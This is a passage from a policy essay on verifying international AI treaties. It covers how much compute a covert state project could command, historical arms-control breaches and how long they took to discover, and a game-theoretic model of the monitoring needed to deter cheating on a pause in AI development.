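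To see what these numbers mean, suppose that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in an ordinary training run.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 | Time for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 2 days | 19 days |

Even at the low end of MIRI's range, a hidden project could exceed the treaty's limit in three days. The limit is therefore effective only at declared sites, and a shortage of chips is the only constraint on a hidden project. A whole project would take longer than the times in the table, since a developer also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and preparing data, and has to connect all the chips so that they work together.

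### The price of secrecy

With a single training run, a covert project can only reproduce what somebody already knows how to build. To get ahead, it has to do its own research with far fewer chips than an open project. In the branch of Plan A in which China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The covert team therefore has about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else. Alexander reports that even a project with the full 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

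Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) offer some support for the idea that AI progress depends on the supply of chips. They study METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, by how long the tasks take humans. Both the horizon and the compute used for AI grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, developers also need compute to discover better algorithms, so if growth in compute halves, growth in the horizon halves too. A hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would then slow down badly. However, the model assumes there is no feedback loop in which software alone keeps speeding up AI research, so the paper can't show whether one would happen. That loop is the main thing a government would hope for from a covert project.

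The project would also be short of people. MIRI's post estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and guesses that without the best 500 researchers, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. An intelligence service could feasibly watch 500 people, and their disappearance would suggest a hidden project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

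A covert project also has no customers, so it earns nothing and its whole cost has to come out of someone's budget. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a developer could automate AI research in secret, lists the objection that a company might have to serve up-to-date models to many people in order to train powerful ones. If so, isolation would slow the project as well as make it more expensive.

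How much the handicap matters depends on the treaty. Under Plan A, the open frontier keeps moving, so a hidden project has to catch up with well-supplied rivals and then overtake them. Under MIRI's halt, the frontier stands still, so a hidden project could start from the best existing methods and any progress would put it ahead. MIRI's treaty therefore needs hidden stocks to be smaller, or searches to be better, than Plan A does, but it also gives the hidden project no new discoveries to copy.

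A company that misuses declared chips faces almost none of these disadvantages. It keeps its staff and customers, and the forbidden run can be a small part of a large data centre's work. Estimates of hidden chips are of little use in that case, where the quality of monitoring inside the data centre matters much more.

### What makes hiding cheaper

Better algorithms let a project do more with the same chips. If they cut the operations needed for a given capability sixfold each year, after two years 10,000 hidden chips could do what 360,000 did before, and the nine-and-a-half-month run in the table would take about eight days. The project would first have to invent the algorithms, read about them or steal them.

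People disagree about whether a small team could invent them. MIRI's post cites early research on recent AI innovations, about two-thirds of which took less computing power to develop and test than 16 H100s provide. The post concludes that controls on chips alone would not stop algorithmic research. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both could be roughly right, because a method that works in a small experiment often works less well in a large model, and a developer can find out only by running the large one. MIRI's treaty is meant to exploit this by requiring any run above 10^22 operations on monitored chips to use methods from an approved list. A covert team could not use a declared data centre to test a new idea at scale, so it would have to use its own hidden chips.

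Reading other people's discoveries takes even fewer resources, and a covert project could do so under Plan A because the plan requires developers to publish their ideas. To limit this, the plan would get most of its progress from adding chips, which can't be copied the way ideas can, and would hold back algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson, whose work on AI-assisted coups was discussed earlier, objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, governments could use an enormous stock of chips for the research that the treaty had prevented. One commenter on the announcement would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, which they think would often gain 15 to 30 years. Governments would then have fewer chips to redirect if the deal collapsed, but a hidden stock of a given size would be a larger share of the total.

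Another commenter wants governments to restrict the spread of research, as they did with military radar. A strong objection, raised in reply, is that if inspectors from each country worked in the other's laboratories and one laboratory found an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would learn it and each could run it in secret.

Theft may save a covert project more work than reading published research does, because a thief can take the finished model. Andrew Lohn told a congressional commission on China in April 2026 that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing. Lohn (2026) notes that models now offer an advantage in hacking, and that Anthropic's Mythos was not on sale at the time, so anyone who wanted to know what it could do had to steal it. A thief might also want the training methods and their users' unwritten know-how. A treaty that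 let developers keep strong models without guarding them well would make cheating easier for everybody else.

AI that does research makes a hidden project harder to find in two ways. First, the project needs fewer scientists, so fewer people might talk. In the earlier example, replacing 800 of 1,000 staff with AI cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 63% to 18%. Second, MIRI's case for watching a few hundred experts assumes that people still drive AI research. MIRI admits that verification would become harder if AI drove it instead, and gives this as a main reason to start early. METR already attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so that change has begun. But a hidden project has to run its AI researchers on its own chips, which leaves fewer chips for training.

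### Why compute thresholds weaken

Negotiators would rather limit dangerous capabilities than the number of computing operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still uses compute thresholds because the science of AI safety is so immature that a rule based on safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) is difficult to specify. Compute thresholds become a worse substitute as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capabilities with fewer operations.

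If developers learn to build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, a law with that threshold, such as California's, will miss some of the world's most capable models. The EU's threshold is lower, so it would take longer to start missing them.

Outsiders also can't estimate the training compute of every model. Epoch AI counts models above various thresholds using public announcements and its own estimates of compute. For thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, it warns that the real number of models could easily be four times its projections. MIRI's proposed treaty would set its thresholds in that range, so it would require developers to report such runs.

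A low threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose a certain capability takes 10^26 operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, developers will reach that capability with 10^24, MIRI's maximum, in about four years. If it falls sixfold, they will need just over two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect this, so their treaty restricts research as well as training and lets the parties change the thresholds. But lowering a threshold brings more harmless projects under inspection, and smaller runs are easier to hide.

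Chips still matter, because a laboratory that trains a model with few operations may use far more on the experiments that made such efficient training possible. A limit on the total number of chips a developer can use for research should therefore stay useful longer than a limit on the size of one run. It is also closer to what inspectors can count.

### Adding up the evidence

Several modest sources of evidence can together make a covert project likely to be detected, even without one excellent source. Suppose that five sources each have a 30% chance of revealing the project. If they are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one reveals it is about 83%.

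The sources are unlikely to be independent. A state that hides its projects well from satellites is probably also good at keeping its staff quiet. Inspectors, spies and analysts may all start from the same chip records, and if those are wrong, they all look in the wrong place. The next table keeps each source's average at 30% and changes only how strongly the sources tend to succeed or fail together.

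| How the five sources are related | Chance that at least one finds the project |
|---|---|
| Independent | 83% |
| Each has a 50% chance against a careless project and 10% against a careful one; half of projects are careful | 69% |
| Each has a 60% chance against a careless project and none against a careful one; half are careful | 49% |
| All five succeed or fail together | 30% |

The averages still overstate the chance of detecting a project run by a careful country. In the 69% row, five sources detect a careless project 97% of the time but a careful one only 41% of the time. An assessor concerned about a major power with an experienced security service should use the 41% figure.

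A sixth source is worth having if it fails for different reasons from the other five. In the 49% row, another source with the same weakness raises the chance of detection to 50%, while an independent one with the same 30% chance raises it to 65%. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for a network tap and a whistleblower. But the three layers that depend on people share a weakness, since a small and loyal staff makes leaks rarer, interviews less revealing and spies harder to recruit. Governments could use these three soonest, so early in a treaty's life the real chance of detecting a hidden project may be well below what you would expect from the number of sources.

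### The chance of finishing unseen

Those percentages are incomplete without a time period, because searchers have more time to find a longer project. If the chance of discovery is the same every year, the chance of finishing undetected is the yearly chance of escaping detection raised to the power of the number of years the project takes.

| Invented example | Chance of discovery per year | Years needed | Chance of finishing unseen |
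|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | 20% | 12 | 7% |
| Large project | 60% | 4 | 3% |
| Small project with better algorithms | 20% | 6 | 26% |
| Large project with better algorithms | 60% | 2 | 16% |

With the slower algorithms, a project of either size would probably be caught. Halving the time needed nearly quadruples the small project's chance of escaping detection and raises the large one's sixfold, even if inspections are just as effective. Estimates of the chance of detection therefore go out of date whenever AI research speeds up. Plan A also assumes that lie detectors and monitoring technology will improve during the 2030s, which would make detection more likely.

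For its own scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes that China would not find it worth trying. A reader objected that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing and cheating even if the hidden project failed. But China would get the slowdown by signing, whether or not it cheated. Cheating would add only the covert project's small chance of success, and discovery might end the deal that was slowing America down. The objection does show that a country may sign for reasons other than safety. The estimate of less than 10% does not by itself show that cheating isn't worthwhile, because that also depends on how much a successful project would gain and what would happen after discovery.

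International authorities could test some of these estimates by experiment. MIRI's post discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to as many chips as a covert team might have, to see how far such a team could get. The experiment would replace guesses about speed with observations, and it would be most valuable after years of a halt, when nobody knew what a determined cheat might have learned. But the project would do some of the research the treaty exists to prevent, and its results would be worth stealing. The post is ambivalent about the idea and leaves the decision to the negotiators.

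## How often earlier limits were broken, and how long it took to find out

Forecasts about hidden AI projects are hard to test until someone has tried to run such a project. But governments and companies have secretly broken limits on biological weapons, nuclear weapons, missiles and an ozone-destroying gas. We know roughly when each breach began and when outsiders noticed, so we can use those intervals as a rough check on estimates such as a 20% yearly chance of discovery. The smuggling of AI chips to China is a more recent case, but it broke a different kind of limit.

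### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was among its first members, but the treaty provided for no inspections. At about the time they signed, Soviet leaders decided to expand their weapons programme and use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian biotechnology organisation. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff at its height, and that the military's own biological facilities probably employed another 15,000.

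In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) finds several reasons for the decision. The General Staff thought germs nobody else knew about would give it an edge over the United States and perhaps China. Leading biologists wanted money for genetics, where the country had fallen behind, and knew the military would pay. An older weapons programme and a large biotechnology industry provided institutions to build on and a cover story. Soviet leaders also had good reason to expect they could keep the work secret.

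FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological programme. The campaign may have contributed to Alibek's belief that the Americans were cheating.

An early warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Davis recalls a senior British official who still called the biological threat nebulous. Proof came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected on a trip to Paris. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately and first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Russia also promised access to the military laboratories but never provided it,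 and under President Putin it again denied that the programme had existed.

About 15 years passed between the creation of Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says the treaty failed because it had no verification and relied on states' own reports.

The case also suggests that whistleblowers are less likely to come forward than the earlier leak example assumed. Most of the 65,000 staff did not know what the work was for. At one virus institute, about 30 of 4,200 staff held the clearance that revealed its purpose. If the same share applied everywhere, some 460 people knew. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in any year, a leak within 15 years would have been 99.9% likely. At one in ten thousand, 15 years without a leak would have been about 50% likely. An assessor relying on insiders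 in a closed state should probably use the lower rate.

Even after the defections, outsiders disagreed about what the programme had achieved. Davis wrote that missiles carrying plague were ready for launch before 1985. In a later co-written history, Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet Union never completed a biological version of the SS-18, one of the missiles Davis mentions.

### Iraq and the inspections that followed

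Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, according to NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, called the purchase of a French reactor "the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming". Israel bombed that reactor in 1981, and Iraq turned to enriching uranium at undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty, checked only what Iraq declared.

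Inspectors had been close to the secret work without finding it. According to a training history from the US laboratory PNNL, every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, a research centre the IAEA already knew about. The press had speculated for years about secret activities, but the IAEA says no hard information was available.

A breach can stay hidden from the body responsible for verifying a treaty long after a rival's spies have found it. Drawing on his work as an inspector in Iraq, Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that early in the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant that turned out to be a major undeclared source of refined uranium ore. The United States had known about it, but the IAEA had not. Western intelligence agencies had also followed Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment so closely that inspectors later arrived with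 lists of serial numbers.

The full programme was discovered only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war, about ten years after the programme had moved to undeclared sites. By then it was close to producing a bomb. After the invasion, Iraq started a crash effort to extract enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection, which might have given it enough for one bomb by the end of 1991. FAS thinks a device using Iraq's own uranium would have taken until at least late 1992. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, the time to respond might have run out before anyone outside the country understood how far the programme had got.

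The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to visit any site and question anyone. Iraq's first declaration was only a few paragraphs long and left out everything illegal. The inspectors expected to need as little as 90 days, but spent about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. They found two key reports on the weapons programme by raiding offices that American intelligence had identified. The IAEA had dismantled the programme by 1994. Kelley regrets that inspectors, afraid of running out of time, destroyed some equipment before anyone had studied it.

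The best-known false alarm also involved Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed the inspectors' finding. Anyone estimating the chance of catching a cheat should therefore also estimate the chance of accusing a government that has complied.

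The experience in Iraq led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must give inspectors more information and let them visit more places, including some that hold no declared nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that inspectors working under the older rules missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker knows of no major failure under the Additional Protocol.

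That clean record is encouraging, but it rests on few cases. Only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol, and inspectors found undeclared activities there. The best systems for other nuclear treaties have also faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat. A system with only a 50% chance of catching each cheat would catch three out of three about one time in eight.

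Inspection coverage is incomplete too. According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements had an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether most of the others had undeclared activities.

Few states have tried to cheat on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker cites a count of seven that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the treaty not to build them, out of more than 180 that promised. Most of the rest probably didn't much want a bomb, so the low rate is weaker evidence of how the United States and China, which both want advanced AI, would behave under limits on it.

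### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. By June 1994 the United States had carried out 749 inspections and the other side 554, according to the Federation of American Scientists. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the vehicles that left, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

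INF Treaty inspections ended in 2001. In a 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, the head of US intelligence said Russia had probably begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. Coats believed that Russia wanted to threaten targets in Europe while the treaty still held the United States back. Continuing the inspections might not have revealed the missile, since inspectors visited only declared sites.

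According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials had concerns about Russia's compliance by 2008. They raised them with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. The delay had both technical and diplomatic causes. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said that Russia had tested the 9M729 that way, then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, so analysts had to show that both involved the same missile.

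Russia denied the charge, saying that the 9M729 missile flew less than 480 kilometres, and offered to put it on display. It also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The Americans replied that displaying the missile would not show how far it could fly. According to Coats, Russia also kept asking for more details to learn how the United States had found out. An accuser may have to choose between proving a breach and protecting the source that revealed it.

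Detection worked reasonably well, but Russia apparently still began deploying the missile in December 2016, more than two years after the public accusation. The United States withdrew from the treaty, which lapsed in August 2019. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia has since expanded its arsenal of such weapons, while the US armed forces have sought new launchers.

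### The gas that gave its makers away

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, partly because members restrict trade with non-members. By 2010, they were all supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 in the air was falling about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions had apparently risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using the gas to make foam, largely because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of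 Bristol and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China.

The breach lasted about five years before scientists announced it. China's government then inspected foam makers and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. As far as anyone has shown, companies were evading a rule that their government had accepted and was willing to enforce once others pointed out the problem. That probably explains why this case ended better than the missile dispute.

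Scientists discovered the breach without having to enter a factory, just as researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions from its diesel cars on the road. But the monitoring stations covered only part of the world, and scientists could not locate the source of the remaining increase.

### AI chips in China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In late 2023, an analysis from CNAS still described smuggling as fairly small in scale. By the summer of 2024, reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* had each found dozens of sellers in China who claimed to have restricted chips.

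Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it. Smuggling, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates of how many chips were smuggled, with more weight on the first. The first estimated chips leaving legal channels. Epoch added up the amounts alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for allegations that might be wrong and increased it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The resulting median was about 530,000. The second estimated chips arriving in China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each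 and added an allowance for buyers who bypassed those sellers, which gave about 700,000.

The estimated total depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, and those cases are 25% of the total, then the total is 600,000. It is 1.5 million if they are 10%, and about 190,000 if they are 80%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

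Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. One concerns the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, a data centre company that the Commerce Department has since blacklisted. Megaspeed imported 50,000 more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites. The Megaspeed figure comes from that gap, and Epoch AI allows that none of those chips may have gone to China.

Earlier estimates from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly similar, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. The median could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though this does not cast doubt on whether large-scale smuggling happened.

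The profits help explain why people take the risk. Epoch AI says that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two deals for which it gives both prices, the sellers received about 28% and 106% more than the manufacturer's price.

In the largest of several cases, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. A smaller case ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. Most of the other allegations have not yet been proved in court.

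Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took longer to accept that smuggling was happening. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he testified that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia. A treaty that tracked chips from the factory would rely on manufacturers' records, so someone other than the manufacturer would need to check where the chips ended up.

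### What the cases imply about the chance of discovery

| Case | Main motive | Scale | Time to discovery | What revealed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Military advantage | About 65,000 staff | 15 years | A defector | Admission, partial access, later denial |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | A nuclear bomb | Several enrichment methods and sites | 10 years | A lost war, then inspectors with intelligence tips | Dismantling and the Additional Protocol |
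| Russia's 9M729 | Missiles to threaten Europe, in the US view | Several battalions | 3 years to suspicion, 9 to public accusation | US intelligence | Deployment, then the end of the treaty |
| CFC-11 in eastern China | Cheaper foam | About 7,000 extra tonnes of emissions a year | 5 years | Air measurements | A crackdown and falling emissions |
| AI chips in China | Profit and demand for compute | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1 to 2 years to clear reports, over 3 to Epoch AI's estimate | Journalists and prosecutors | Prosecutions and tighter rules |

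Outsiders took 33 years in total to discover the first four cases, counting the missile from the first suspicion. If the chance of discovery were the same every year, that would be about 12% a year. A two-year project would then have a 77% chance of finishing undetected. A twelve-year project would have a 22% chance, compared with 7% at the 20% yearly rate in the earlier invented example. With only four cases, the true yearly chance of discovery could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

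The sample is also biased in both directions. It leaves out breaches that nobody ever found, so 12% may be too high. South Africa built nuclear devices in the 1980s and dismantled them before telling the world in 1993. This was not a breach, because it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it built them, but it shows that a state can finish a secret weapons programme and reveal it only when it chooses. But historians write more about spectacular failures than about cheats caught in the first year, which would make 12% too low.

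Baker argues that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown, because states usually want others to know that they have the bomb. That reasoning works less well for AI, because a government that used a hidden model to break into foreign networks would lose much of the benefit by announcing it.

Formal inspectors did not make the first discovery in any of the five cases. In Iran, too, an exiled opposition group rather than inspectors exposed the secret nuclear work in 2002. North Korea is a partial exception, since IAEA inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors have been better at preventing cheating at declared sites. Baker knows of no state that has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive inspection. A government that wants to cheat on an AI treaty would therefore probably avoid well-monitored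 data centres, and the treaty would need spies, defectors and chip records to find what it was doing elsewhere.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

China never agreed to the American export controls, and selling restricted chips is legal there. Reporters could count the sellers because the sellers advertised. A Chinese agency that secretly bought chips in breach of a treaty would not advertise, so outsiders would lose one of their best sources. The smuggling therefore shows that large quantities of chips can cross a border despite a ban, but not how many a treaty signatory could hide.

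Smugglers moved roughly 3% of the world's AI compute into China, about twice the top of Plan A's range for a covert Chinese effort. That range assumes much stricter American enforcement than export controls have had, so it would look too low if enforcement didn't improve.

AI training is also harder to detect from a distance. Distant stations can pick up CFC-11 in the air and tremors from nuclear explosions, although negotiators in the 1963 test-ban talks could not agree on how many inspections were needed to tell small tests from earthquakes. A training run releases nothing that such a station can recognise, and its heat and power use look like those of any other large computing job.

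Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector has to judge what a system could do instead of testing for a banned substance. Hiring inspectors who can judge this will be expensive. According to the paper, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

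The most serious difference is speed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, shorter than even the three years it took the United States to suspect the Russian missile. A treaty would need a 68% chance of discovery each year to have a 90% chance of catching a two-year project before it finished. That is nearly six times the rate estimated from the four older cases.

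## Setting the amount of monitoring a treaty needs

A treaty can deter secret AI projects even if it catches fewer than nine in ten of them, as long as cheating is worth less, on average, than complying. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible, so an agreement should make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side does better by keeping its word.

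Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. In *Inspection games in arms control* (1996), Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues define it as a model of an inspector who checks whether someone is keeping a legal obligation they may want to break. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan applies the idea to a pause in frontier AI development and also asks how much monitoring the two countries would agree to pay for.

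### The least monitoring that deters

In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower agree to stop advancing their AI for a fixed period, and each then decides whether to advance in secret. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If one country cheats, monitoring finds proof an average of m times per month. If proof arrives within the response window of w months, the other country restarts development and the cheater gets R, the payoff from racing. If proof arrives later or never, the cheater gets T.

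The chance that w months pass without a finding is e^(−mw), so the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country does at least as well by complying as by cheating if that chance is at least

(T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is what a successful cheat gains over complying, and the denominator is the difference between succeeding and getting caught. Solving for m gives the model's deterrence condition:

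m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

In a worked example, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Payoff | Calculation | Value |
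|---|---|---|
| T: advances while the other pauses | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

A side that cheats gains 0.7 compared with complying if it succeeds, and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time. Because it stands to lose about twice as much as it could gain, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. At that chance, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. With a 12-month window, monitoring must find cheating at an average rate of 0.032 times per month, or once every 31 months. The RAND figures with c = 1 give a similar answer. If discovery also leads to a race under those figures, the required chance is 0.6/1.6, or 38%.

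The 12% yearly chance of discovery estimated from the four older treaty breaches is about 0.01 findings per month. At that rate, cheating in Gan's example would be worth about 2.95, well above the 2.5 from complying. Monitoring would have to be about three times as good as in those cases to remove the incentive to cheat.

### Deterring a breakout and stopping one

If someone attempts a breakout anyway, it still has a 68% chance of success. The 32% chance of failure deters only a government that knows the odds and weighs them the way governments do in the model. It gives little protection against leaders who overestimate their ability to keep a breakout secret, or against an agency that would gain more from cheating than its country would.

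A treaty meant to stop such projects needs much more monitoring. Inspectors would need 0.19 findings per month to hold a project's chance of success to 10%, six times the 0.032 needed for deterrence. Under the participation condition, monitoring must not cost either country more than it gains from cooperating, C − R. That gain is 1.5 in the example, and Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27m, so the most they would accept is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. That is enough for deterrence, so the agreement is possible, but inspectors would discover only 49% of breakouts in time. A rate of 0.19 would cost each country more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

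### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan assumes that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

The speed of that research depends on compute, and both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

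| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so the countries are better off with the agreement until the window falls to 6.9 months, at month 18.9. At month 24, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for that much monitoring.

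If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, so anyone who started cheating after that date could not catch up before the pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation could be sustained only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9. A compute stock that doubled every three months instead of six would have the same effect.

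A treaty's fixed deadline for detecting violations can therefore become too long, even if everyone complies. Detection within a year is fast enough at the start of Gan's pause. But if a breakout begins in month 12, detecting it ten months later would meet the deadline and still come more than a month after the follower had caught up. Negotiators could shorten the deadline over time or limit the growth of compute. Gan treats that growth as given, but MIRI's treaty and Plan A would both track new chips from the factory, so either could slow it.

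When rivals are closely matched, the follower can catch up sooner. A follower still six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at least begin one if that cost were halved.

### How far to trust month 18.9

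Gan calls the calibration illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The result is very sensitive to those values. If a government believes, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead would be decisive, and values a breakout at 10 instead of 3.2, the required chance of discovery rises to 83%. Reaching it takes 0.15 findings per month, nearly three times the rate the countries would pay for.

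The assumed catastrophe risks matter as much. The example uses lower risks than the development scenario in the rest of the paper, which gives unrestrained development a 75% chance of catastrophe. With that scenario's risks, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because nobody would believe a threat to restart before month 6.1. If the 75% is cut to 25%, cooperation becomes less valuable and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The finding that the window shrinks is therefore much more reliable than any particular date.

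The example also counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. But with the same calibration, a leader that did nothing until the pause ended would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Counting overtaking as success therefore makes sense only if overtaking is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use its temporary lead for hacking. If all that matters is who builds that AI first, the follower gains much less by cheating than T suggests.

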